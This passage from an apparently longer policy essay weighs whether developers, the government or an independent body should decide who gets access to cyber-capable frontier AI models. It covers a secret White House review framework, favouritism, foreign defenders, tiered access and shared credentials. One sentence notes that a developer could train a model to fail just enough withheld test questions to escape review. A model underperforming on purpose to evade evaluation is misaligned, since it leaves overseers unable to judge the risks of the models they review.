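Taking part also has risks. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service warned that a federal collection of threat data and model details would attract attackers. Under the June order, the Treasury leads the clearinghouse. On 1 December, Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that financial regulators had appeared before a House committee after a breach of a Treasury system. Whether or not the breach affected Gold Eagle, it makes the Research Service's warning more credible.

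Gold Eagle's published tasks do not include deciding who may use a model. But on 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was making those decisions. An anonymous source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for new models. CNBC also reported, citing one person, that future rollouts would require explicit government approval of the partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the same reporting, so it is not separate confirmation.

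A White House official denied the story. The official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, that contact with government experts is voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company can voluntarily send officials a list of partners out of fear of what will happen if it doesn't. Commerce had just shown what it could do. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

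In November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to every tier of its Cyber Verification Program, including individuals, whom it aims to review within two days. Its rules involve the government only in reviews for the highest tier, so officials are unlikely to be checking each person. They may still influence which organisations get a new model first, or approve the general arrangement, which would fit a narrower version of CNBC's report.

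### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 4 August officials went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. They decided not to publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition
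- it excludes open models
- developers must keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log everyone who uses it
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge

The choice of trusted partners was still unclear, and outsiders could not tell whether foreign governments would qualify. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

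OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the review framework and sent the White House joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House reportedly accepted their request to keep running certain comparison tests during development without government interference. It makes sense to consult companies that know the technology, but these three compete with developers who were not consulted. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published.

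In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies did not know how to qualify for membership, which it described as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A security chief who wanted a place could not tell whether to send Washington a certificate, provide a list of customers or hire a lobbyist.

As of 10 September, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as continued self-regulation. An audit of a developer's safety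 controls might not examine how the developer treats applicants it refuses.

No text of the framework, list of partners or test for choosing them seems to have been published by early December. Organisations that want the newest model before everyone else may therefore depend on officials who publish no rules, while most applicants deal with a developer that publishes at least some.

### Favouritism, secrecy and foreign defenders

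Officials could use a secret list to reward their friends. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It also points to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to designate a "supply chain risk".

The example is hypothetical, and the think tank names no organisation that officials kept out for political reasons. It also accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the lack of known cases offers little reassurance, because nobody can see the list. The criticism does not come only from the administration's political opponents. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan's readers to expect something "arbitrary and burdensome", and called the arrangement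 a de facto licensing regime.

Officials can reasonably keep the questions used to test a model secret. If the questions became public, a developer could train a model to fail just enough of them to escape review, and some questions might reveal how to attack real systems. These reasons don't justify hiding the criteria that make a water company eligible. Export officials publish the rules for a licence but withhold the intelligence on a particular buyer, and officials who choose trusted partners could do the same.

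Foreign defenders complain instead that they cannot plan. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the government had shown it was willing to remove the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, warned that this would add to other countries' frustration with US technology and undermine American exports. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile.

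American officials have a reason to want American companies to get access first, because they can investigate an American company more easily if someone steals its access. But attackers work across borders, so if a French hospital cannot find a flaw in software that a hospital in Ohio also uses, criminals can practise exploiting it in France before attacking the hospital in Ohio.

The government's delays also matter less to people who can use another model. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, warned in late June that restricting access to the most advanced American models risked undercutting President Trump's pro-innovation strategy for winning the AI race. Three weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Fable. The framework reportedly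 says it does not restrict open models after release.

One objection to letting developers decide is that private companies then choose who may defend themselves. The best reply is that developers compete, so a tester whom Anthropic refuses can still apply to OpenAI. This holds only if each company makes its own decision. If one official list covered both, a tester left off it would be shut out of both.

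### Proposals for an open process

Several proposals would keep the government involved but require it to explain its decisions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the restriction. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question what it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called in October for strengthening the June order so that the country relies on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

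These proposals mainly concern the release of models, so they would help an applicant only if the new rules also covered the choice of partners. For instance, a court could review a decision to block GPT-7 but hear no case from a water company that was never invited to use the model.

### Matching the gate to the capability

Who decides matters less when fewer applications need strict vetting. Under an approach called differential access, a developer shapes access to give defenders an advantage and requires strict vetting only for capabilities that warrant it.

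The developer first tests what the model can do for attackers and defenders. It then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source libraries. Next it rates possible users on how much others depend on them and how securely they could use the model. It can then choose among three approaches, and plan the staff and technical controls it needs:

| Approach | Capability | Who gets access |
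|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk | Almost anyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Users who pass identity checks, under monitoring |
| Deny by default | Highest risk | A few selected defenders |

A rural water company shows why the developer needs both ratings. Thousands of people depend on it, but it may have nobody who could guard a powerful model. The developer could refuse the company or let a trusted third party use the model on its behalf. In the strictest version, an operator such as a government agency has sole access to the model and carries out simulated attacks for other organisations. The water company then receives a list of its weak points without needing a login.

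Managing access through a third party solves the security problem better than the fairness problem. Somebody still has to decide whether a water company or a bank gets tested first, and an operator with a long waiting list would need published priorities as much as a developer does. Thieves would also have a strong reason to target an operator that held access for hundreds of organisations. The arrangement is most attractive for capabilities so dangerous that a developer would otherwise offer them to almost nobody.

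### One credential for several developers

An independent body could start by checking a person's identity, certificates and record once, then issuing a credential that several developers accept. This would be a smaller job than deciding every application. Like reciprocity between agencies that grant security clearances, it would save applicants from repeated vetting.

Britain already does something like this for research on official data. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers who have suitable qualifications or experience, complete training and sign a declaration. They can then work in secure environments run by different organisations. Each project still needs its own approval, so accreditation confirms that a researcher is competent but doesn't by itself give them access to data. A tester's credential could similarly confirm their identity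 and the checks they have passed, while each developer decides which access tier the tester's work requires.

Card payments show what can go wrong when companies share refusals. A bank that stops handling a shop's payments because of suspected fraud can add the shop to a Mastercard database called MATCH. Other banks check MATCH before taking on a new shop, and an entry normally lasts five years. Mastercard does not verify the entries, so a shop listed by mistake usually has to persuade the bank that added it to remove the entry.

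The earlier screening example shows how much a shared error could cost. Out of 10,000 applicants, 20 intend misuse. A review catches 80% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate applicants. Suppose that everyone wants access to models from two developers, and that different reviewers make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Reviews | Legitimate applicants refused everywhere | Malicious applicants admitted somewhere |
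|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer reviews everyone | 20,000 | 25 | 7.2 |
| One shared review | 10,000 | 499 | 4 |
| One shared review, and a second reviewer for every refusal | 10,515 | 25 | 7.2 |

With separate reviews, a legitimate applicant is denied access to both companies' models only if both developers wrongly refuse them, which happens to one in 400. With a single shared review, this happens to one in 20. A shared review also gives attackers one chance to pass instead of two, but the four attackers who pass can use both companies' models.

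If a second person reviews every refusal, the number of excluded defenders falls back to 25, with about half the work of separate reviews. But all 7.2 malicious applicants who get through now have access to both developers, so shared approvals suit the lower tiers better.

Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so an applicant whose residence card its software cannot read may already fail both companies' checks. If the two companies always made the same mistakes, separate reviews would leave all 499 legitimate applicants without access, and a shared credential would leave them no worse off. Nobody has published data on how often the companies disagree, but the companies could measure this by sending each other a few hundred anonymised files.

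A shared credential is therefore safer when it records facts, such as "this passport is genuine" or "this certificate is valid until March", instead of decisions, such as "refused by Anthropic". Another developer can use these facts and a tester can correct them, which isn't true of a refusal.

### Where the differences show up for an applicant

The three answers would treat the hospital's tester differently in four respects. The column for an independent body is necessarily a guess.

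| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the tester read the criteria? | Partly. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, while OpenAI gives general factors | Not for trusted partners | Yes, if its charter requires it |
| What might bias the decision? | Revenue from customers and fear of bad publicity | Politics, and its own agencies' wish to use the model | Whoever funds it or appoints its members |
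| How fast is it? | Two days to two weeks under Anthropic's targets, and minutes to suspend a user | Up to 30 days for a model, with no published deadline for choosing partners | Probably weeks for an appeal |
| Who can reverse a refusal? | The same company, with no published appeal | Nobody, under the June order | Its own appeal panel, or a court if the law allows |

Speed is the strongest reason to leave first decisions and suspensions with the developer. An outside panel that took three weeks to act would be too slow to stop an attack, but it could still correct wrong refusals, which would be better than having no appeal. The independent body is therefore best suited to hearing appeals and checking samples of each developer's decisions. It could start with a few experienced reviewers and two developers that agree to accept their rulings.

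The government's intelligence is most useful for warning the developer about particular applicants. Officials could send each warning with a reason that the developer may pass on, at least in summary, and not intervene in ordinary applications. This would also make favouritism harder, because officials would have to name the organisation they object to and record their grounds.

An independent body could not fully protect applicants from the government. If its panel told Anthropic to admit a Canadian hospital, the Commerce Department could still block the hospital's access with an export order. Only Congress or the courts can limit the department's power to issue such orders.
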